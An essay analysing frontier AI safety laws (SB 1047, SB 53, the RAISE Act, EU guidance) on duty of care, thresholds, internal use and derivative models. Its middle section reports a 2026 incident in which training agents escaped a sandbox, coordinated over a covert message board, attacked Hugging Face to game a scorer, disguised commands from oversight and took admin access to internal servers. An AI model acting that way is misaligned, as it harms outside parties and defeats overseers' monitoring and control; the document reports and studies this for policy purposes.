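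Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage. The expected loss, P × L, is then $500,000. If a $200,000 safeguard would remove the risk, the developer should buy it, but if the only effective safeguard costs $2 million, the formula does not require it. But nobody knows P. If one expert puts it at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100, the expected loss is either $50,000 or $5 million. The developer could skip even the $200,000 safeguard if the first expert is right, but would have to buy the $2 million one if the second is. Courts rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, and deaths are hard to convert into dollars, but any judgement about reasonable risk has to deal with the same uncertainty.

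Section 22606(b) listed four considerations, none of them conclusive, for a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

1. the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
2. how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it;
3. how the protocol and its implementation measure up against those of other companies whose models are about as powerful;
4. how well and how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

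The last of these lets a court examine the developer's work as well as its protocol, such as whether staff followed up a worrying test result. The comparison with other developers is harder to apply. A company well ahead of its competitors may have nobody to compare it with at the time when its model poses the least familiar risks. The comparison also covers how well competitors follow their protocols, which a court would have trouble establishing for companies that are not part of the case.

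### Three cases

Particular cases make the standard easier to judge. In each case below, someone uses a covered model and then causes harm on the scale of class (A) or (B).

Harm caused by information from a model is not critical harm, however severe, if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the same information elsewhere. The text leaves a judge to decide what counts as "reasonably" accessible. A page near the top of a web search surely qualifies, but a scanned report in a foreign archive probably doesn't. The answer is less clear when anyone can download a document but only a specialist can follow it. A model that copies out the document adds nothing to what is public. But if the model explains the document and corrects the user's mistakes, it provides new information that the user could not have found elsewhere, so the exclusion probably does not apply.

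A model might cut an expert's work from ten years to one, even though the expert would have managed to cause the harm without it. On the but-for reading, this harm does not count. But the bill's phrase is "materially enabled", and a judge could find that saving nine years is material help, because the expert might have given up, run out of money or come to the attention of the police in that time. The same facts would fit SB 53's definition more easily, because it uses the looser phrase "materially contribute" and specifically mentions expert-level assistance with weapons.

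A developer deciding on a release also has to consider more than one expert. A model that saves time may make no difference to the most determined person, but it may make the harm possible for many others who would otherwise never have finished the project.

**The model supplies one missing step.** The user has everything else from other sources, and the missing step is not public. This is the clearest case of critical harm, because the user would have failed without the model. It doesn't matter that the model supplied only a small part of the whole. But if an ordinary person could have looked up the step and this user failed to find it, the public-information exclusion applies, even though this user would have failed without the model.

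Even when the harm counts, the developer may not have broken its duty of care. A judge would still have to decide whether the developer should have discovered that the model could supply the step. A careful developer could miss a step that looks dangerous only to someone who knows the rest of the plan. But a developer whose own tests had produced the step would be much harder to excuse.

### From legal standards to capability thresholds

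Engineers can't measure "unreasonable risk" directly, so companies work backwards from a harm. They describe how someone could cause it, identify what a model would need to be able to do to help, and choose tests for that ability. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the company has to respond, for example by adding safeguards or restricting access.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) convened experts to discuss how to standardise such thresholds. It recommended estimating numerically how much harm to expect from hazardous capabilities, as the nuclear and aviation industries do for their own risks, and using systematic qualitative analysis where this fails. A simplified estimate for cyberattacks multiplies the number of serious attempts in a year by the increase in their chance of success and by the loss from each success. In an invented example, if there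 are 20 attempts a year, a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, and each success costs $500 million, the model adds 20 × 0.02 × $500 million, or $200 million, of expected damage a year. Safeguards that block 90% of the model's help to attackers would reduce this to $20 million. Real numbers would be very uncertain, but writing them down at least helps people see which assumption they disagree about.

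SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, but it does not set the level. The EU's *Code of Practice*, reproduced on an unofficial website by Zacherl (2025), goes further by requiring companies to describe and justify each risk tier and outline the safeguards for it. Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far, which gives them time to prepare the safeguards. CSET points out that companies still choose how much risk to accept, but because they choose in advance, they cannot relax the criteria when a release is approaching.

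In 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In the same year, it determined that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

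These thresholds correspond fairly well to the harms in SB 1047. Astra's classification covers the abilities behind (B) and (C), and Anthropic's thresholds cover (A). The CB-1 finding alone would have made (A) relevant to Opus 5.5, because an ordinary person cannot necessarily find out how to make a weapon that specialists already know how to make. CB-2 covers novel weapons, which could be even more dangerous because the world may have no defences ready against them.

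Both determinations describe what a model can do, but whether the risk is unreasonable also depends on who gets access, how well the safeguards work and how many people are trying to cause harm. A model above a threshold may pose an acceptable risk if its safeguards are strong, and a weaker model may pose an unacceptable one if anyone can download its weights.

### Foreseeing what users will do

One objection to the whole approach is that a developer cannot know what millions of users will do with a general-purpose model, and may not be able to tell in advance what a court will consider reasonable. The original RAISE Act also prohibited deployment at an unreasonable risk, and the law firm A&O Shearman noted in *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) that the Act left the meaning of "unreasonable risk" to later regulation or litigation.

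The section-by-section summary's reply is that negligence law already requires everyone to take reasonable care, and holds those who don't liable for the foreseeable harm that results. This is a good answer to the point about users, because negligence law does not require anyone to predict what a particular person will do. A rental company that leaves the keys in its lorries overnight can foresee theft without knowing who the thief will be. Likewise, a developer can foresee that someone will try to use a capable model for cyberattacks, and OpenAI and Anthropic already test for the main dangers in classes (A) to (C). The objection is stronger against class (D), which could include harms that nobody has thought of yet.

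The reply is less convincing on vagueness. A negligence case usually begins after an injury, when the court knows what went wrong and can ask whether the defendant should have prevented it. SB 1047's duties would have begun before training, and the Attorney General could have sued over an imminent threat to public safety, so a court might have had to assess a catastrophe that had not happened. Courts can also decide what a careful driver does because they have seen many road accidents, but they have no comparable experience with frontier models.

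Rejecting SB 1047 left developers subject to the vague standard, because ordinary negligence law still applies to them. That law lacks the bill's four considerations, which would have given a court somewhere to start. The bill also told developers to consider guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which could have made the standard clearer over time. But some of the bill's vagueness was unnecessary, since it could have specified a number of casualties, as SB 53 and the original RAISE Act both did.

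## Managing risk from before training to after release

Once a developer knows which harms its protocol must address, it has to decide when to act against them. SB 1047 spread the developer's duties over the model's whole life, starting before training began.

### Before training

Some precautions are needed before training because they are hard to add later. Model weights become worth stealing while training is still under way, and a thief needs to copy them only once. The California Legislature therefore required developers to put cybersecurity protections appropriate to the model's risks in place before training began. The protections had to account for "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled, well-funded attackers, such as foreign intelligence services, that typically try to stay inside a network for a long time. These attackers also use physical break-ins and deception, and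 encryption is little help if a caller can talk a technician into giving up a password. The protections had to prevent unsafe modifications too, such as an employee with authorized access stripping the safeguards from a copy.

A written security policy is poor evidence that the security measures work. It is better to hire a team of attackers to try to copy a dummy file out of the system that will hold the model's weights. If they succeed without setting off an alarm, training should wait. If they fail, the developer learns less, because a hostile state has more time and money than the hired team.

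The developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. The bill does not define "promptly", but a protocol can. It might require staff to stop a small training run within ten minutes of an order given on a Sunday night, and someone outside the team to confirm that every machine has stopped. A drill like this is easy to hold before the main run starts, and it quickly shows whether anyone can reach the people with the authority to stop that run.

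### During training

A model can acquire a dangerous ability halfway through training. SB 1047 required a testing procedure but set no dates for tests during training, so a developer could have waited until the model was finished. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) is stricter and asks companies to run lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. The company chooses and justifies these points, which might depend on elapsed time, the compute used so far or the number of people with access. A worrying result leads to a deeper assessment, and a full assessment is required before the model goes on the market. To show that the tests work, a company can keep dated results from each trigger point, so that readers can later see when an ability first appeared and what staff did about it.

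Models can also do damage while carrying out training tasks. Developers often train models as agents that take actions on a computer, such as running code, over many steps. They run these agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep the agents' actions from affecting anything outside. Passing one test is weak evidence that a sandbox will contain an agent. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox that the company had tested and validated.

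### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, although the company had enabled neither in many of the training environments. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who dealt with it did not know about the messages or understand their significance. They fixed what they took to be a security problem, and the evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

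On 8 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have no solution. Agents stuck on such tasks set up a new message board and looked for ways to cheat. From 11 to 13 July, a large group of them broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running an unreleased model carried out most of the attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part.

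When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI did not know its own agents were involved. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert inside OpenAI led to an investigation, which connected its agents to the attack a day later.

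OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, while others refused. OpenAI quotes agents that called the activity unethical and left, and one that hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task but continued when another agent posted "GO".

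The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly assumed that it would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. News coverage often described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce those within hours of setting up the board. Hiding the answers better would therefore probably not have prevented the attack. Telling the agents that they could report a task as impossible might have been more effective, and OpenAI says it now trains its models to report such tasks.

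The investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information from their report, although they state that the report notes any other removal important to their conclusions. They also relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, so the figure of 700 is an estimate. The agents in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated had disguised some of their own commands, though only on a small scale. A developer that wants to use logs as evidence should keep them where the agents can't alter them.

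OpenAI had left many of the protections it uses for customers switched off because it wanted to measure what the models could do. In a later test, it found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but it was not running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques after it knew what to look for.

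Researchers told Axios that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of incidents besides OpenAI's, across all the major AI companies.

The attack proves that a model can harm outsiders before release, though not that it can cause critical harm, since exposing limited private data falls far short of mass casualties. Nobody outside OpenAI could use the model mainly responsible, and the company never meant to sell it, so a protocol that started at release would have missed it. Forlini raises the possibility of a similar attack on a bank or a hospital. The same skills would work there, but these agents targeted Hugging Face to look for information about their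 test, and they would have needed another reason to attack a hospital.

### Internal use

SB 1047 applies lighter rules when a developer uses its own model for purposes "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model, or to compliance with the law. The bill treats every other use by the developer like a public release, even if the model stays inside the company.

Before any such use, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm. It had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, to the model. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill prohibited the use. The developer also had to submit a statement of compliance to the Attorney General within 30 days of the first such use.

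Which rules apply depends on the purpose for which the model is used. The lighter rules apply when staff give the model exam questions to measure its ability, but the stricter rules apply when an engineer asks it to fix the company's payroll software. A developer can have the model write practice problems for its own further training under the lighter rules, but probably not for training its successor, because the exception covers only the training of "the covered model". The stricter rules also apply when employees use the model for everyday work and report its faults, because they are not using it exclusively for evaluation.

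There are good reasons to be strict about internal use. A model doing real work often needs access to the company's code and servers, where its errors have consequences. It may also be more capable than any model available to the public. Misbehavior on the company's own systems is especially serious because they hold the weights and the safeguards. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went on to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

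The line is weak because it puts the Hugging Face incident on the side with fewer duties, since OpenAI was evaluating its models. If SB 1047 had been law and the models had been large enough to be covered, the duty to assess them first and the ban on unreasonable risk would not have applied. OpenAI would still have had the duties that start before training, including cybersecurity and reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks. A prosecutor could also have argued that running tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards was not a "reasonable" evaluation.

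Some leniency is unavoidable before testing, because the developer doesn't have results yet. But the developer can know in advance what the model will have access to during a test, and the bill would have been better if its stricter rules had depended on this as well as on the purpose of the model's use. OpenAI has moved in this direction by requiring monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for successful actions.

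### Reporting internal use to the state

The enacted laws replace SB 1047's ban on risky internal use with duties to plan and report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights and explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". The law defines neither "extensively" nor "internal use", so a company could argue that an evaluation lasting a few days is not internal use.

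The company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York has adopted the same duty, as has Illinois in SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes New York's frameworks as identical to California's, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists internal use among the topics an Illinois framework must cover. The National Law Review and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) describe New York's arrangements. For Illinois, Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) names the agency, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains the schedule.

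| State | Recipient | Usual schedule | Other schedules | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months | The developer picks a reasonable one and informs the office in writing | January 2026 |
| New York | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months; state guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter | The developer and the office agree on a reasonable one in writing | 1 January 2027 |
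| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Every three months | The agency must agree to a reasonable one | Start of 2027 |

California gives developers the most freedom, because a company there can set a different schedule without the state's agreement. The state also exempts the summaries from public records requests and limits access to officials with a specific need to know. New York's office may share its summaries with other government bodies, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

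None of these summaries would arrive in time to stop an attack. Under New York's guidance, a company would have until 30 October to summarise its assessments for a quarter that includes July, and the attack on Hugging Face was over within days. Incidents fall under separate duties with much shorter deadlines. The summaries are more useful as advance notice to a state that a company is running powerful models with reduced safeguards. Even this depends on how thorough the company's assessments are, because the law requires a summary of "any assessment", however superficial.

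### Giving outsiders access

After release, many more people can find uses for the model that its developer missed. A protocol can limit this risk by requiring access in stages, perhaps first for a few outside testers, then for a limited group of customers and finally for everyone. Both Californian texts allow for early testing. SB 53 does not count access as deployment if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and SB 1047's pre-release duties apply to commercial or public use, including "foreseeably public" use.

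Releasing a model in stages helps because small trials miss rare problems. Suppose a model gives seriously dangerous help in one conversation out of 100,000. If 1,000 testers have ten conversations each, there is about a 10% chance that any of them encounters the problem. If 100,000 customers then have ten conversations each, the developer can expect about ten cases and will almost certainly have at least one. If the developer instead released the model straight to ten million users, it could expect about 1,000 cases. The smaller release only helps if someone spots the cases, so before each expansion the protocol should require the developer to show that its monitors catch examples planted by staff.

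Staged release also relies on the developer's ability to reverse a step. A developer that runs the model on its own machines can add a filter or cut off a customer. An open-weight release ends that control, so it should come last, if it happens at all. Before releasing the weights, the developer also needs test results for the model without its filters.

### After release

A model that was safe enough in January may not be in June, even if its weights haven't changed, because users find new ways around its safeguards and other companies build tools that make it more capable. SB 1047's yearly review covered the developer's safeguards as well as its protocol. The EU's code also requires a review at least every 12 months, and an earlier one if the company has reasonable grounds to think that its framework, or its compliance with it, has been or will be materially undermined. Samwald and colleagues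 give serious incidents and near misses as examples, including those involving similar models. After July 2026, a company with agents like OpenAI's would have had good reason to review its own framework.

SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm in one of four ways:

- a model acts on its own rather than at a user's request;
- someone steals, leaks or gains unauthorised access to the weights, or the weights escape;
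- technical or administrative controls fail critically;
- someone uses the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable critical harm.

The Hugging Face attack fits the first and third of these. It less clearly meets the general condition, because an event can reveal a risk without increasing it. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting could have made that argument, and the definition would have been better if it had also covered events that reveal a serious risk.

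Reports and alarms only help if someone with authority acts on them. OpenAI's staff had seen part of the problem six weeks before the attack, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. The company has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, the people on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An outsider can check whether staff follow this rule by comparing the times of each alert and pause. METR also wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work.

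### Full shutdown and withdrawal

A full shutdown under SB 1047 stops training, the model and every derivative that the developer controls. If a customer has fine-tuned a version that runs on the developer's servers, that version stops too. If another company runs a licensed copy on its own servers, that copy probably stops only if the contract lets the developer switch it off.

Stopping everything at once can also be dangerous, because a hospital network or an electricity company may depend on the model by then. The bill therefore required the developer to consider, as appropriate, whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, which it defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. This duty did not give such customers a right to keep the model. A sensible protocol would list these customers in advance,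 require them to have a fallback, and set the order in which the developer disconnects all customers. A drill with one of the listed customers would test whether its fallback works.

When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company operating the computing cluster also had to be able to promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or run models. It had to record who the customer was and how the customer paid, assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and keep records of these steps for seven years. The shutdown requirement gave society a second way to stop a model if its developer couldn't or wouldn't. But the bill did not say when an operator should shut down a customer's resources, and only developers had a duty to consider critical infrastructure. A state agency could not order a shutdown directly, although the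 Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction.

A full shutdown, as defined, covers only copies that the developer controls, so it does not cover published weights. No definition could do much more, because people may have stored the files on private machines in many countries. The developer could stop its own copies, warn that the model is dangerous and ask others to delete it, but could not force them to. The duty on cluster operators would not help either, because it starts only when a customer uses enough computing power to train a covered model, and running a finished one takes far less. Stolen weights are also outside the developer's control. For published and stolen copies, the decisions that matter are the ones the developer makes before training and before release.

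Withdrawing a model that the developer still controls is easier, but stopping the model does not delete its weights. Security measures have to continue while the weights are stored, because someone can steal them or restart the model. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. A protocol should require an inventory of all remaining copies, including backups, and name the person who can approve a restart. Staff can check the withdrawal by trying to run the model with old passwords and access keys.

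### The burden on research

These precautions take time and money before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. Many research models may prove harmless, but a team would still have to arrange security, a way to stop the model and a written protocol before trying a promising idea. OpenAI reports that strengthening its safeguards after July took substantial engineering effort and caused significant costs and delays in its frontier research, including a pause in some training.

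A developer can't know that a model is harmless until it has trained and tested it, and the Hugging Face attack happened during that work. Part of OpenAI's cost came from adding precautions late. SB 1047's cost threshold excluded small projects. If preparing for a $100 million training run cost a hypothetical $2 million, it would add 2% to the bill, and much of the same security could be reused for the next model. Few university laboratories could afford such a run, and New York's law exempts qualifying academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

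The complaint is stronger against SB 1047's rule on internal use. Suppose a researcher wants a covered model to mark another model's spelling tests. This use carries very little risk, but the company would first have to complete the full assessment because the purpose is not exclusively related to evaluating the covered model itself. The company would need the assessment before release anyway, but a research model might never be released. The EU's code handles this better because companies following it run lighter tests during development, match their effort to the risk and can reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

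## What counts as a derivative model and who answers for it

SB 1047 would have required the developer of a covered model to manage the risks of its derivatives, many of which other people would make. The scope of that duty depends on which altered copies count as derivatives and when the person who alters a copy becomes responsible for it.

### Four kinds of derivative

The California Legislature defined a covered model derivative as any of the following:

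1. an unmodified copy of a covered model;
2. a copy with post-training modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning";
3. a copy that someone has fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million;
4. a copy combined with other software.

The bill covers downloaded and stolen files by counting an unmodified copy as a derivative. The second kind includes a copy whose safeguards someone has switched off, or one modified to search the web. The fourth kind is very broad because almost every product built on a model combines it with other software.

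A fine-tuned version of a covered model counts as a new covered model, rather than a derivative, if the fine-tuning uses at least 3×10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million. The person who fine-tunes it becomes a developer and, before starting, needs a protocol, security measures and a way to shut the model down.

### What the thresholds cost

Suppose a chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. It does 1.44×10^18 operations an hour, so a dollar buys 7.2×10^17. At that rate, $10 million buys about 7×10^24 operations, and 3×10^25 operations cost about $42 million.

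The speed is realistic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) assume a slightly higher speed for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, at half its peak of 989 trillion operations a second. The price is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. At $1 an hour, 3×10^25 operations cost $21 million, and at $4 they cost $83 million.

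With the $2 price, the two definitions create three bands:

| Computing power for the fine-tune | Cost | What the result is, read literally | Duties of the person who fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 7×10^24 operations | Up to $10 million | Neither a derivative nor a covered model | None |
| From there to just under 3×10^25 | $10 million to $42 million | A covered model derivative | None |
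| 3×10^25 or more | $42 million or more | A new covered model | All the duties of a developer |

The lowest band would cover practically every hospital, start-up or hobbyist that fine-tunes a model, because $10 million rents 1,000 of these chips for almost seven months. The middle band is easy to overlook. thezvi correctly tells readers that the law does not apply to them if they spend less than $10 million on fine-tuning, but at these prices they would not become developers until they had spent $42 million. If the rental price fell to about 48 cents per chip per hour, 3×10^25 operations would cost $10 million and the middle band would disappear.

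### The gap below $10 million

A fine-tune that costs $9 million costs too little to count as the third kind of derivative, and the second kind excludes fine-tuning. Read literally, the bill therefore has no category for the most common type of modified model.

The consequences are smaller than they appear, because the bill also uses the broader term "post-training modification", which covers any change to a model's capabilities, including by fine-tuning, with no minimum cost. A developer's tests would still have had to assess what others could do with a cheap fine-tune. But other duties, such as full shutdown and incident reporting, apply only to covered models and their derivatives. A developer could fine-tune its own model for $5 million, sell the result, and argue that a full shutdown need not include it. A prosecutor could answer that the developer was just finishing the training of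 its covered model. Still, it is very unlikely that anyone meant to leave room for the developer's argument.

The gap looks like a drafting mistake. In its July 2024 summary of the bill, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described derivatives as including copies fine-tuned with less than 3×10^25 operations, and mentioned no minimum cost. The final text uses the same phrase about $10 million to define both a covered model and a derivative, probably because someone copied it to keep the definitions parallel. A minimum cost makes sense for a new covered model because it protects small companies from a developer's duties, but for a derivative it removes the cheapest modifications from the original developer's responsibility. The two amounts would also have diverged over time, since the bill adjusts the $10 million for inflation only in the definition of a covered model.

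A court could have closed the gap by reading "not exceeding" as applying to the operations and the cost together, so that every fine-tune below the threshold for a new covered model would count as a derivative. This reading strains the grammar a little, but it makes the two definitions fit together exactly. The court could also have held that a cheaply fine-tuned copy belongs to the fourth kind as soon as someone runs it with other software. That reading is less attractive because it would make the third kind almost redundant.

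The bill's purpose is the best argument for closing the gap. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model. It uses the $10 million figure separately, to determine whether the person who fine-tunes the model has obligations of their own. An earlier version of the bill had the same aim. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it counted a hazardous capability even if that capability would appear only after fine-tuning.

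A summary has no legal force, though, and lawyers disagreed about what the bill's text meant. Pillsbury, another law firm, treated any fine-tuned covered model as a derivative. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, reported that a fine-tuned derivative needed at least 3×10^25 operations, but the bill says "not exceeding" that number. The bill was vetoed, so no court had to decide which reading was right. Deleting the cost phrase from the definition of a derivative would have solved the problem without giving small companies any new duties.

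### Copies the developer controls

SB 1047 gave the developer duties that require foresight, such as testing and safeguards, for all derivatives. It limited duties that require access to a copy, such as security, incident reporting and full shutdown, to derivatives "controlled by the developer".

This division is sensible because a developer cannot secure copies on other people's computers, but it can consider how those people might use the model before releasing it. However, the bill does not define control. A developer clearly controls a model on its own servers, but not copies that other people have downloaded.

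Responsibility is harder to assign when a customer fine-tunes a model through a paid interface. The customer uploads the data and decides what the model should learn, but the weights never leave the developer's servers. The developer can stop the modified copy at any time, so the developer probably controls it. The European Commission similarly suggests in its guidelines that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified a model, and gives fine-tuning through an interface as the example. The original developer could therefore count as the modifier even though the customer chose the data.

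The bill also limited how a developer could pass its liability to others. It would have voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to customers in exchange for access to the model. A court could also have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability, and if that structure would otherwise have frustrated the recovery of penalties or damages. Without this rule, a company could have released its riskiest models through a subsidiary with no money.

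### The European one-third rule

Under the EU's AI Act, the main duties fall on a model's provider, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies the model also becomes a provider, but the European Commission addressed this in non-binding guidelines in July 2025. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

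For a model trained with 10^26 operations, a third is about 3.3×10^25, very close to SB 1047's threshold. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the European threshold rises to 3.3×10^26, while SB 1047's stays the same. The Commission chose a relative threshold because running the same data through a larger model takes more computing power. This is a reasonable way to measure how much someone has changed a model, but it is backwards as a measure of danger, because outsiders can alter the most powerful models most extensively before taking on any duties.

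Companies often keep their training compute secret, so a modifier may be unable to work out a third of it. If the modifier cannot be expected to know or estimate the figure, the Commission instead uses a third of 10^25 operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. That much compute costs only about $4.6 million at the prices assumed above. A modifier of a 10^26 model therefore faces a threshold ten times lower if it does not know the model's training compute, which gives it a good reason to press the original provider for the number.

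When a modification reaches the threshold, the modifier's duties depend on the original model. If it was an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier only has to document its own changes and data. If it was a model with systemic risk, the modifier has to notify the Commission, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and meet the other requirements for such models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes it as mainly a rule for the future.

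The guidelines also treat the original provider differently from outsiders. Anything a provider does to its own model after the main training run remains part of the same model's life cycle, however much computing power it uses. An outsider can cross the one-third line, but Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines do not settle whether several small modifications can cross it together. SB 1047 had the same weakness, since four separate fine-tunes of 10^25 operations each would have exceeded its threshold in total, but the text has no rule for adding them up.

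### Adding up the total in California and New York

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations includes the original training run and all later modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Counting them together avoids the problem of small steps. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) mentions fine-tuning only for California's threshold, but New York's amended act follows California's closely and appears to count operations the same way.

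Suppose a company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and later adds 2×10^25 of fine-tuning. Under SB 53 the total is 1.1×10^26, so the company now has a frontier model. SB 1047's fine-tuning rule would not have applied, because it required the original model to be a covered model.

Counting the total raises a different problem when an outsider does the fine-tuning. Anyone who spends $1,000 fine-tuning a published frontier model ends up with a model whose total is above 10^26 operations. SB 53 limits the term "frontier developer" to a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, which seems to exclude this person. But this limit could exclude too many people. If one company trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and another adds 3×10^25, the model exceeds the threshold although neither company did so alone, and it is unclear whether anyone counts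 as the frontier developer.

### The distillation clause

Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the answers of a larger one, the teacher. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability for far less money. The original RAISE Act, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces, counted a student as a frontier model if its teacher was one and the student's computing power cost more than $5 million.

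The clause would mainly have covered the cheaper models that large companies distil from their own best ones, because the act applied only to "large developers", meaning those that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on training such models. A newcomer that spent $6 million distilling a competitor's model would have made a frontier model, but it would have had no duties because its spending was below the threshold.

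The definition also has limits that an engineer could exploit. It covers distillation only when the student model is trained by supervised learning, which teaches it to reproduce example answers, and when the student is smaller than the teacher but has similar capabilities. A company could instead use reinforcement learning, with the teacher grading the student's attempts and rewarding the good ones, and this arguably falls outside the definition. The clause may have survived New York's amendments, since the National Law Review lists it in an account that also covers the state's new oversight office.

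The table compares what each rule would cost to trigger, using the same assumptions of 4×10^14 operations a second and $2 an hour.

| Rule | Threshold | Approximate cost | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, fine-tuning | 3×10^25 operations and over $10 million | $42 million | The person who fine-tunes becomes a developer |
| EU guidelines, original trained with 10^26 operations | A third of the original, or 3.3×10^25 | $46 million | The modifier probably becomes a provider |
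| EU guidelines, systemic-risk model of unknown size | 3.3×10^24 operations | $4.6 million | The modifier probably becomes a provider |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations in total | $139 million | The result is a frontier model |
| Original RAISE Act, distillation | Over $5 million | $5 million, or 3.6×10^24 operations | The student is a frontier model |

### Hard cases

Some ways of changing a model fit these definitions badly. One is to train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that runs alongside a model and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. SB 1047 defines fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of the trained model, so training an adapter may not count as fine-tuning. The modified copy would then be a derivative of the second or fourth kind, whatever it cost. If the same person merges the adapter into the main weights, the model gives essentially the same answers, but on a literal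 reading the copy falls into the gap below $10 million. This difference in legal status is hard to defend, because it depends only on how the weights are saved.

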